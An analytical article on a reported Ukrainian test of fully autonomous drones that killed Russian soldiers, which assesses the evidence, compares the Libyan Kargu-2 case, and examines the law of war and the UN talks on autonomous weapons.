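# The autonomous drone killings in Ukraine, the law of war and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

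## What happened in the drone test, and how well is it established?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same definition and says many states share it (ICRC, 2026). For decades, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs search for vehicles and people on land. Since 2014, governments have discussed at UN meetings in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need their own rules.

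In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that ten drones acting without human control had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. The British magazine New Scientist published the claim on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Other outlets repeated the story within days, and some European commentators concluded that autonomous killing had outpaced the law. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim. How much it establishes depends on what Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know and what he meant by autonomy, a word that manufacturers, soldiers and journalists use for quite different machines.

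### Remote piloting, terminal guidance and full autonomy

In remote piloting, a person steers the machine the whole way, usually while watching its camera feed, and decides what to hit. For example, in a December 2024 operation near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian soldiers still controlled their ground robots by hand, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

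An operator cannot pilot a drone remotely without a working link. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that at long range the operator often cannot see the target because it is beyond the radio horizon or the enemy is jamming the signal.

A common remedy for signal loss is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Ukrainian firms build the software into small modules, made up of a chip and sometimes a camera, that fit many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine's defence ministry and the defence technology cluster Brave1 tested such modules from seven companies and published the conditions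 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed. The ministry calls the hands-off phase "fully autonomous mode" but states that a human still makes the decision to strike.

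With full autonomy, the software picks the target as well. People decide where the drone will search and when it takes off, but nobody looks at the particular man or vehicle before the drone attacks. The test that Kokhanovskyy described in London was fully autonomous in this sense, if his account is right.

The step from terminal guidance to full autonomy can require little new hardware, because both use a camera and a recognition program. Smith makes this point in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* about systems that still needed a person to choose the target but could already navigate alone, keep operating under jamming and complete the strike. A product description therefore seldom shows which of the two a drone has. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported on a drone that Ukraine uses for mid-range strikes and whose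 optical system allows "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". A drone with those functions could wait for an operator's approval or attack without it.

### The account given in London

Kokhanovskyy was a professional computer game player and then an entrepreneur in the games industry before he moved to drones. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026) is the most detailed retelling in the Ukrainian press. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reproduces many of the quotations and gives the same sequence of events.

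A Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters (small four-rotor helicopters), each carrying its own AI software. The unit had programmed them to fly to a particular section of the front three to five kilometres away, a flight of about ten minutes. On arrival the drones switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched the area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. From then on the operators had no link to the drones, so they received no video and could not call off an attack.

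After the test, the unit sent piloted drones to look at the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy described all this as a single trial that the military never took further. By his account, the obstacle is a defence ministry rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, while dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* describes it as a ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. Both versions are hard to reconcile with the ministry's purchases of terminal guidance, which is AI used in the final stage. Glavcom's version makes more sense. Under it, a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target, and AI may help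 with everything before that.

### How strong is the evidence?

Everything published about the test goes back to one man, Kokhanovskyy, who was not present. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that he said so himself, and that a military unit, which he did not name, carried out the trial. His role is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) calls him a drone maker and technology supplier. PCWPlus's Hungarian magazine article *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* says his present company took no part, though he has first-hand knowledge of the project. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, on an aviation news site, instead refers to "his aircraft" and says his company sent the drones that checked the result. A supplier who heard the outcome from the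 unit could well be accurately informed, but his account would still be second-hand.

Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in saying that full autonomy worked at the first attempt. He sells drones and told New Scientist that he would love to work without the ministry's restriction. He is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors in which people are involved only at the last step, as Small Wars Journal noted in June. But he told the story at an event held by his own government's embassy, and it embarrasses that government, which officially keeps people in control of every strike. That makes it less likely that he was only advertising.

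The physical evidence is thin. No recording shows the drones attacking, so the people who reviewed the test inferred the deaths from what the piloted drones found afterwards. Artillery or other drones on the front line could also have caused the damage, so the inference depends on how well the unit knew what was there before the launch. Even if the ten quadcopters were responsible, the known facts don't establish whether the software recognised two men as targets or a truck with the men in it or beside it. This matters because the legal and moral argument is mostly about machines that select people. The ten drones also produced few results for a weapon that supposedly leaves nothing alive. Most of them must have found nothing, missed, or struck something that another had already hit.

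This gap comes partly from the method. In the August article in Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako points out that drones working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack hard to check and easy to deny. The piloted drones that inspected the area presumably had cameras, so pictures of the aftermath may exist. They would show that someone died there, but not how a drone came to attack.

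Reports also differ on place and date. Mako puts the test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, Small Wars Journal's June item puts it near Bakhmut, and several others name both towns. Chasiv Yar lies just west of Bakhmut, so this difference matters little. The dates are harder to reconcile. Kokhanovskyy said "two years ago" in June 2026, which means mid-2024, and Tom's Hardware also gives 2024. But Glavcom, SOFX and Glavnoe all place the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which best fits the one in 2023. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2023* (2023), a daily report by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, records Ukrainian attacks in the Bakhmut direction that August. By mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. Either Kokhanovskyy's "two years" was nearer three, or he had a local counterattack in mind. A secondhand account can easily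 be wrong by a year, but the discrepancy makes it harder to match the story to a known unit and day.

Repetition has made the claim sound firmer than it is. Kokhanovskyy's "a couple of soldiers" became exactly two in Niles's report and "several" in Glavcom's, which adds that the inspection confirmed the deaths. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. An AI program wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's entries as its official view. None of these pages adds a second source. Svitan, the only commentator who describes the technology differently, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its connection well past the point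 of return. That would make it a fallback for piloted missions, whereas Kokhanovskyy described drones that a unit sent out with no intention of controlling them. Perhaps the same software can do both, or Svitan was talking about another product with the same nickname.

Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment on the test, SOFX reports. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment, which was not involved, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that choose and attack targets on their own. He added that Ukraine observes the law of war and takes great care to avoid civilian deaths. Soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's film *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* also say that people still decide whether to attack. These statements describe normal practice, and a single trial by another unit would not contradict them. The practice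 may also change. Kokhanovskyy said that officials were talking to defence companies about loosening the rule.

The story is technically plausible, although independent surveys of the war found nothing like it in regular use. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025, and CSIS, according to The Decoder, found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that find, select and engage targets independently. But such surveys could easily have missed a one-off, unannounced test, and the test needed only ordinary technology: an autopilot that flies a set route, a camera, and a recognition program that can tell a truck or a person from the ground around it. Making such a drone attack something is much easier than making it attack only the right targets, and Kokhanovskyy did not claim that the drones could do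 the latter.

The test probably took place roughly as he described, because the technology was feasible and his claim goes against his government's official position. It is plausible but unproven that drones killed soldiers in the test. There is no evidence beyond his word that the drones' software picked out those soldiers as targets.

### Earlier claims to be the first

People had made this claim about drones before Kokhanovskyy's. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates for the Security Council, delivered its final report with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*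 (2021). The passage on the retreat, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, describes attacks on convoys and fleeing soldiers by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It describes the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, although many newspapers read it as reporting the first such killing. The "or" leaves open which kind of drone struck whom, and "capability" describes what the weapon could do. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis from the law of war centre at West Point, the US military academy, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied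 that the drone was autonomous and said that an operator carries out its missions. But the ICRC's *Loitering munitions* (2023) points out that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the panel's report came out.

The Ukrainian case is stronger than the Libyan one in one respect, because the claim comes from the side that used the drones. Kokhanovskyy says outright that they chose their own targets and that people died, whereas in Libya outside investigators attributed autonomy to a weapon and its maker then denied it. But the Ukrainian case is weaker in that no outside body has looked into the test near Bakhmut, while a UN panel had at least examined the Libyan campaign as a whole.

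According to dev.ua, New Scientist's article also mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian attack drones with AI were finding and striking targets without human help, but that Ukrainian forces used them against vehicles and not infantry. The difference matters for the software, because a tank has a more constant shape than a man lying in a trench. But military vehicles usually have people in them, so if the 2023 reports were right, autonomous drones may well have killed soldiers before the "Terminator" test, or around the same time if the test took place during the 2023 counteroffensive. Kokhanovskyy's account is new because someone on the side responsible has publicly acknowledged deaths. In August 2026, Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cited a New York Times report of three deaths in July that experts believe a Russian drone caused without a human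 in the loop.

### The law of war and the UN talks

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how armed conflicts are fought. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of who started the war or what technology is used. In 2019, the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons affirmed in the first of their guiding principles that it continues to apply fully to all weapons systems. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) cites this principle.

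The main treaty governing attacks in a war between states is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under its rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Commanders must take precautions by verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Forces may not attack soldiers who are hors de combat (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are disabled by wounds or sickness. Article 36 requires a state to check whether a new weapon is legal before using it.

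The UN talks take place under a different treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Its parties, now 128 states, can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has worked on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has repeatedly called for a ban, but the CCW still has no protocol on these weapons. A drone like the ones Kokhanovskyy described therefore falls under the same general rules as a rifle or an artillery shell.

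## What did European outlets and commentators say about the law?

Several outlets and commentators who took up Kokhanovskyy's story in June and July 2026 concluded that autonomous killing had developed faster than the law. Others disagreed, and the debate centred on four claims. Some writers said that no law covers autonomous weapons. Others accepted that law exists but thought that the UN talks were moving too slowly to keep up with the weapons. Some objected on moral grounds that killing by machine takes away the victims' dignity and the attacker's responsibility. People in the Ukrainian arms industry argued that a country under invasion cannot risk restraint.

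Much of the European news coverage retold the New Scientist article. iGuRu.gr's *Πλήρως αυτόνομα drones χωρίς ανθρώπινη επίβλεψη σκότωσαν στρατιώτες* (2026), published in Greek on 11 June, adds no legal argument of its own. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, stated as fact that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones. PCWPlus followed in Hungary on 13 June.

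Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), published in Lithuania on 12 June, called the test a turning point in warfare in its headline. It also relayed that the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the current legal position on fully autonomous weapons, and that the information about the ministry's ban came from defence company sources at the embassy event. The public therefore knows of the ban mainly through the companies it restricts. It is unclear whether the ban already applied when the unit ran the test.

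Four academics made most of the original arguments: a lawyer in Exeter, an international relations specialist in Budapest, and ethicists in Zurich and Oxford.

### "No binding international law"

The plainest claim that no law applies came from the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a staff item of 12 June, said that "no binding international law actually exists to address" such systems and that technology was ahead of the law. This is true only in the sense that no treaty deals with autonomous weapons by name. Readers could easily conclude that the Ukrainian unit was free to do as it liked, although the general rules on attacks still applied to it.

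Stavros Atlamazoglou, writing on the same day in The National Interest's *Ukraine's Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026), called the test "a new, and not entirely positive, milestone in modern warfare". He also wrote that the Ukrainian military had revealed the weapon, although the news came from the head of a company. The difference matters legally because an army that announced such an attack would be acknowledging its own conduct and could expect to have to defend it as lawful. Kokhanovskyy could not acknowledge the attack on Ukraine's behalf.

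The fullest legal analysis came from Aurel Sari, professor of public international law at the University of Exeter. His post *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, online by early July, assumed the reported facts were true and applied the ordinary rules on attacks to them. Sari explained that most of those rules depend on the circumstances. For example, a weapon must have a reasonable chance of hitting its intended target, and a missile that is very accurate in daylight may be less accurate at night or in bad weather. He argued that if the Ukrainian operators made sure before launch that there were no civilians in the area, they had already distinguished soldiers from civilians and the drones did not need to.

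Sari nevertheless found three difficulties:

- Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the targets. The operators could not finish this before launch, because the drones had yet to choose whom to attack. The drones themselves therefore had to be able to recognise, for instance, a soldier who was hors de combat.
- The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If the drones could not recognise a surrender, using them may have broken this rule even if no Russian soldier tried to give up.
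- Attacks on soldiers can damage civilian property. The drones would have had to weigh that damage against the military advantage, or at least hold back where there was a risk of it.

Each of these would breach rules that already bind Ukraine, so Sari's analysis contradicts the claim that no law applies. It doesn't settle whether the test was lawful, because that depends on what the software could recognise and what the operators knew about the area.

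Sari also doubted the story. He found it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on its performance, and pointed out that drones without explosives could have demonstrated the targeting at much less legal risk. The lack of data is less odd than it seems, since a front-line unit may have cared more about whether the drones killed anyone than about measuring their performance.

Péter Marton, who teaches international relations at Corvinus University in Budapest, wrote in *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine / Halálos, autonóm fegyverhasználat Ukrajnában* that in places along the front an attacker will meet only military targets to a depth of 40 to 50 kilometres. But some civilians always remain in built-up areas, even after a siege of many months, and an AI system would need quite different abilities to tell military targets from civilians there. The reports do not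 give the test's location precisely enough to show which description fits.

Even people who disagree about whether autonomous weapons are acceptable have judged them by existing law. Dix (2026), in *Autonomous AI warfare*, an essay from early June, noted that David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to think that autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law. He now believes that engineers can program them with a "moral code".

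### Talks that lag behind the weapons

A 17 July piece in the Romanian newspaper Evenimentul Zilei argued that autonomous killing had outpaced the law. It is more accurate to say that the law exists but the negotiations are slow. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave a broader warning on 6 July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said time was running out to set international rules before AI outpaced humanity's ability to control it, according to *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* (Wilkins, 2026), published by the American news site Common Dreams.

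In *The AI arms race*, dated 18 June 2026, the British group ForcesWatch made the slightly different argument that military AI was "changing and breaking fundamental ethical, societal and legal conventions". If armies are breaking legal conventions, the problem is at least partly enforcement, and a new treaty would not necessarily solve it.

In July 2026 the expert group in Geneva had still not finished its text on autonomous weapons. According to ZN.UA's *У Женеві 128 держав погодили міжнародні правила для автономної зброї*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, 128 states agreed on a non-binding document in September. So anyone who wrote in July that governments had failed to produce specific rules in time was right.

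"Outpaced" also suggests that the weapons arrived too quickly for diplomats to respond, and this part of the claim is weaker. By mid-2024 the Geneva talks had run for about ten years, and the ordinary technology in the drones cannot have surprised the negotiators. The talks were slow mainly because states disagreed and any one of them could block a protocol.

Two of the academics also questioned how new the weapons were. In *Drohnen im Krieg*, published on 28 June, the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked Markus Christen, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, whether drones that kill autonomously were a turning point. He answered that they were one more step in a long effort to automate killing on the battlefield. He said the landmine was perhaps the first simple example, and he also mentioned artillery shells that select which tank to hit while in flight. Christen acknowledged that drones, unlike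 mines, can pursue their targets, but he thought both weapons operate in a limited area where soldiers know they are lawful targets.

Marton made a similar comparison with heat-seeking missiles, which have steered themselves towards aircraft for decades. In his view, a drone like the Kargu-2 differs only in that it also searches for its target. He thinks experts who deny that such weapons are autonomous are confusing autonomy with self-awareness. A spam filter, for example, decides which messages are legitimate without being aware of anything.

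These comparisons weaken the idea of a sudden break, but they do not show that the existing law is good enough. Most states concluded that the general rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them by treaty. Christen's remark about lawful targets also leaves out the soldiers Sari was worried about, who are hors de combat or trying to surrender.

Commentators were complaining about slow regulation before the news from London. By August 2025, an article in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* had described regulators struggling to keep up with innovation at the front. Just before Kokhanovskyy's claim appeared, Dix responded to reports by the British broadcaster Channel 4 and others that Ukraine was sending fully autonomous Hornet drones into "kill zones". He concluded that "the pragmatics of warfare are fast overtaking the ethics of humanity", but allowed that Channel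 4 might have confused the drone's navigation with the ability to choose targets. Many commentators were thus already expecting an autonomous killing when Kokhanovskyy described one, which may help to explain why some asked so few questions about his evidence.

### Dignity and responsibility

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the main moral objection in the original New Scientist article of 10 June. She argued that killing by machine takes away the dignity of the people killed and the responsibility of the attackers. If she is right about dignity, an autonomous attack could be wrong even if it followed every rule on targeting.

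Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May and quoted by Dix, had already called for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, partly to protect human dignity.

Responsibility came up more often in the coverage. Small Wars Journal asked in June whether the programmer, the commander who launched the drones or the government that permitted the test should answer for the deaths, but did not answer the question. Holistic News' *The War Machine and the Vanishing Human Hand*, an essay published on 21 July 2026, also discussed who bears the guilt for autonomous weapons.

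Part of the disagreement is about whether a drone decides anything. Small Wars Journal described a machine that killed on the basis of "a decision made entirely on its own". Christen told SRF that he would not yet call what the drone does a decision, just as a mine does not decide to explode when somebody steps on it. He thought it natural to look for the responsible person among those who built and launched the weapon. Sari wrote of a decision delegated to the machines, but he held that those who planned the attack still had the duty to verify targets.

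Christen also observed that armies have long tried to distance their soldiers from the people they kill, but that remotely piloted drones have made killing visible again because the operator watches it on a screen. He did not apply this to the test, but the ten drones in it sent back no video. Full autonomy would therefore undo that effect, because nobody on the attacking side would see the death.

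### A country that cannot afford restraint

Ukrainian manufacturers made the bluntest case for necessity. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the drone company Vyriy, told a gathering of AI arms makers in Kyiv that robots might kill Ukrainians in 50 years, but "the Russians will kill us in a year". The Wall Street Journal printed the remark on 19 June, and Rational Political Positions' *AI in warfare* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Babenko accepted that the technology might be dangerous but argued that defeat was the nearer danger. Like Kokhanovskyy, he sells drones and would gain from looser rules.

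A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. Stephanovici (2026) reported in *Ucraina trimite roboți de luptă în locul soldaților* that Kyiv was ordering tens of thousands of combat and supply robots to reduce its losses and make up for missing troops. The Romanian report, published on 4 June, drew on the Italian newspaper Il Post. Its headline included a quoted wish that the robots not become "like Terminator". An army can replace soldiers with machines and still have people choose the targets.

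Marton gave a more specific military reason for the test. In spring 2024, Russian forces began using drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect, and for a time they had the advantage. Ukraine needed a way around Russian jamming, and drones that need no signal were one option. This explains the test well if it took place in mid-2024, but not if it was part of the 2023 counteroffensive. Marton suspected that the story came out in 2026 because Ukraine expects to use autonomous AI much more widely and now has the opportunity.

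Before the test became public, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst of Ukraine's military AI, said in an interview that Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority" and had no regulation limiting military AI, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*. The country had only a non-binding white paper, which promised both to avoid limiting military AI and to comply with international law. Her account appears to conflict with the ministry's ban on full autonomy, unless the ban came later or is an internal instruction that the ministry could drop without changing any law.

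Unlike Ukraine, Britain had not been invaded, but its government was also considering giving weapons more autonomy. Dix quoted the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying that there "must be a human in the loop" but that it must also be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Dix called this self-contradictory. Carns may have meant that human approval should be the normal rule, with exceptions, but how much that rule would restrict autonomous weapons depends on how broad the exceptions are.

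### Official silence

Neither the Red Cross nor any government or UN official seems to have commented publicly on the test in June or July. Gerald Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal in August that Kyiv was unlikely to confirm the test. It has little reason to, since confirming it would invite the legal questions that Sari raised.

Officials did speak about autonomous weapons later in the summer. Asia Times mentioned a call by the UN and the Red Cross for urgent controls shortly before government experts met in Geneva. On 7 September, Teraz.sk's *Türk je znepokojený správami, že na Ukrajine zabíjajú autonómne drony* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was concerned about reports of autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine. By then the New York Times had reported on the Russian drone attack in July, so the officials may have been responding more to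 that case than to Kokhanovskyy's.

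## Can a drone set to attack everything it finds respect the rule of distinction?

Russian soldiers fighting in Ukraine are lawful targets, so their deaths in the test do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law. But a drone that attacks everything it finds does not distinguish between people, so those who launch it must do so in advance, which they can only do by choosing an area and a time in which everything it might find is a lawful target. They may be able to rule out civilians on an empty stretch of the front, but they can hardly rule out medics, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, who turn up wherever there is fighting.

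### Lawful targets

Article 48 of the ICRC's text of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* sets out the rule of distinction, which applies at all times and covers objects as well as people. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become military through their use. A civilian vehicle that soldiers borrow to reach the front is a lawful target only while they are using it. A weapon that looks for such vehicles is likely to hit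 similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. The published accounts do not describe the truck that the drones reportedly hit near Bakhmut.

A soldier is a lawful target even when he is asleep. But Article 43 does not count medics and chaplains as combatants, and the law of war protects them from attack. Article 21 protects medical vehicles. Drones instructed to destroy everything they encountered, as Small Wars Journal described them, would also attack medics and ambulances. A unit can often know that no civilians live in a sector, but it can seldom know that no medic will be there in the next half hour, especially once the first drone has wounded someone.

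Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Recognition software could follow these rules crudely, because it gives each detection a confidence score and its makers choose the score above which the drone attacks. But a high score for "person" only means that the image looks like a person, who may be a civilian. The ICRC argues that deciding someone's status takes a judgement about context that engineers cannot turn into numbers in a target profile (the description that triggers a strike). In a mode that kills "everything it sees", the software does not resolve doubts about whether a target is civilian, so the unit had to resolve all of them before launch.

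### Is an emptied zone enough?

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that he cannot direct at one, or uses a weapon whose effects he cannot limit as the law requires.

Those who think a zone emptied of civilians is enough point out that many lawful weapons cannot tell one person from another. An artillery shell kills whoever is in the trench, and the gunners comply with the law by choosing the trench. Sari's point about operators who had already ruled out civilians rests on the same reasoning, and he added that the drones would then have been less autonomous than the news reports suggested. A quadcopter's short range also supports their case, because its small battery does not allow a long search and the unit reportedly chose one section of the front a ten-minute flight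 away.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the most detailed case for this side. It argues that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons, so a weapon with poor recognition is lawful in some places and unlawful in others. It gives the example of an imaginary enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside. The attacker can either drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons fairly reliably. The quadcopter would kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that if the command centre is important enough to justify the bomb, using the drone is also lawful, and the attacker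 must choose it because it would kill fewer civilians.

One objection is that the bomb kills the secretary by accident, while the drone selects her as a target. The article replies that the attacker's target is the command centre in both cases. The drone makes no decisions and only carries out a process that a person started. A bomb is also even less able to distinguish a secretary from an officer.

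The ICRC disagrees about what counts as an attack. In its view, each time the weapon selects and strikes someone is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The strike on the secretary is then an attack on her, and the building's status as a lawful target does not make it lawful. The treaty does not settle which view is right, because Article 49 defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. On either view, a person has to judge legality before launch, but the ICRC's view requires him to judge every possible strike on a person rather than one attack on a place.

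The example also fits the test less well than it first appears, because its attacker has chosen a particular building, whereas the Ukrainian unit chose a section of the front. That section could be a specific military objective if it was, say, a defended trench line, because land can qualify through its location (the ICRC mentions a hill). But if it was only an area where Russians were likely to be, nobody had directed the attack at a specific objective before the drones found one. If the section included part of a town, Article 51(5) would raise a further problem, because it forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one.

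The ICRC considers clearing the area of civilians necessary but not sufficient. Whoever activates the weapon must also make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. By the time the ten drones began to search, the unit's observations from before launch were at least ten minutes old. Near a town, a civilian could have come out of a cellar in that time.

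The user must also know what will set the weapon off. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon meant for enemy vehicles without knowing which other objects could trigger a strike. This requirement is hard to meet in a test, which is meant to show what a weapon does. The unit may have tried the software on a training ground first and so have known roughly what to expect. If it had not, testing the weapon in combat would have been doubtful even in an area without civilians.

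An attack in an emptied zone can therefore comply with the rules that protect civilians, provided the unit had recently watched the area and kept the search short. It is not known whether this unit did so.

### Surrendering to a drone that nobody is watching

Article 41 protects a surrendering soldier as hors de combat only if he clearly expresses his intention to surrender, and a wounded or sick soldier only if his condition leaves him unable to defend himself. In either case he must also refrain from hostile acts and from trying to escape.

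The Protocol contains no general duty to give soldiers a chance to surrender before killing them. In the ICRC's text, Article 42 requires such a chance for a person who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress and landed in enemy territory, unless he is clearly engaging in a hostile act. Since the drafters wrote the duty for that one case, the natural reading is that it does not cover other soldiers. Pilots and gunners attack troops without warning, and the lack of a warning does not make those attacks unlawful. On this argument, the Ukrainian unit did not have to offer the Russians a chance to surrender before the drones struck.

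That is probably right, but the attacker still has to respect a surrender that soldiers offer without being asked. Although nobody can surrender to an artillery shell in flight, soldiers can often hear and see a quadcopter coming, and some have time to drop their weapons and raise their hands in front of its camera.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether ground troops can surrender to an aircraft. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by Majors William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law at US military colleges, describes the dispute. The strict view is that such a surrender never takes effect, because the crew cannot take anyone into custody. During the Iraq war, an Apache helicopter crew received legal advice reflecting this view and killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. The more common view, which Biggerstaff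 and Chiaramonte share, is that the validity of a surrender depends on whether the attacker could realistically accept it in the circumstances.

A Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" invites Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. A soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline and raises both hands when a quadcopter appears. The operator moves the drone up and down to show he has understood, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. In November 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry released a video of at least one soldier surrendering this way. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte concluded that these surrenders are valid because the operator can see the soldier, answer him and lead him away.

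The drones in the test had no operator who could do any of this. If that meant surrender to them was not feasible and so never took legal effect, as a defender of the test could argue, an army could escape the duty to accept surrenders simply by cutting the link to its own drones. Article 41 requires only that the soldier express his intention clearly, and the US military's law of war manual, which Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote, does not allow troops to refuse a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. A Russian soldier also cannot tell a piloted quadcopter from an autonomous one. If he had seen Ukraine's instructional video, he would have had good reason to think that raising his hands might save him.

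Taking prisoners is still a practical problem. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a study by the Geneva security governance centre DCAF, divides surrender into attempt, processing and completion, with separate limits on force at each stage. A drone working alone could at most respect the attempt by flying on. Soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands until it had gone. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, but a soldier who only wants the drone to leave does none of these. Armies therefore have a military reason not to build drones that spare soldiers who appear to surrender, even though the law seems to call for it.

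### The wounded and the ban on leaving no survivors

The rule on wounded soldiers is less strict on attackers than many critics suppose. It protects those whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an attacker's duty therefore depends on what he can see. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear whether a man is helpless, and must spare him if he is. The pilot of a fast jet cannot tell, and the law does not require him to. The article relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War and under which commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. It also notes that a badly wounded soldier who goes on fighting remains a lawful target.

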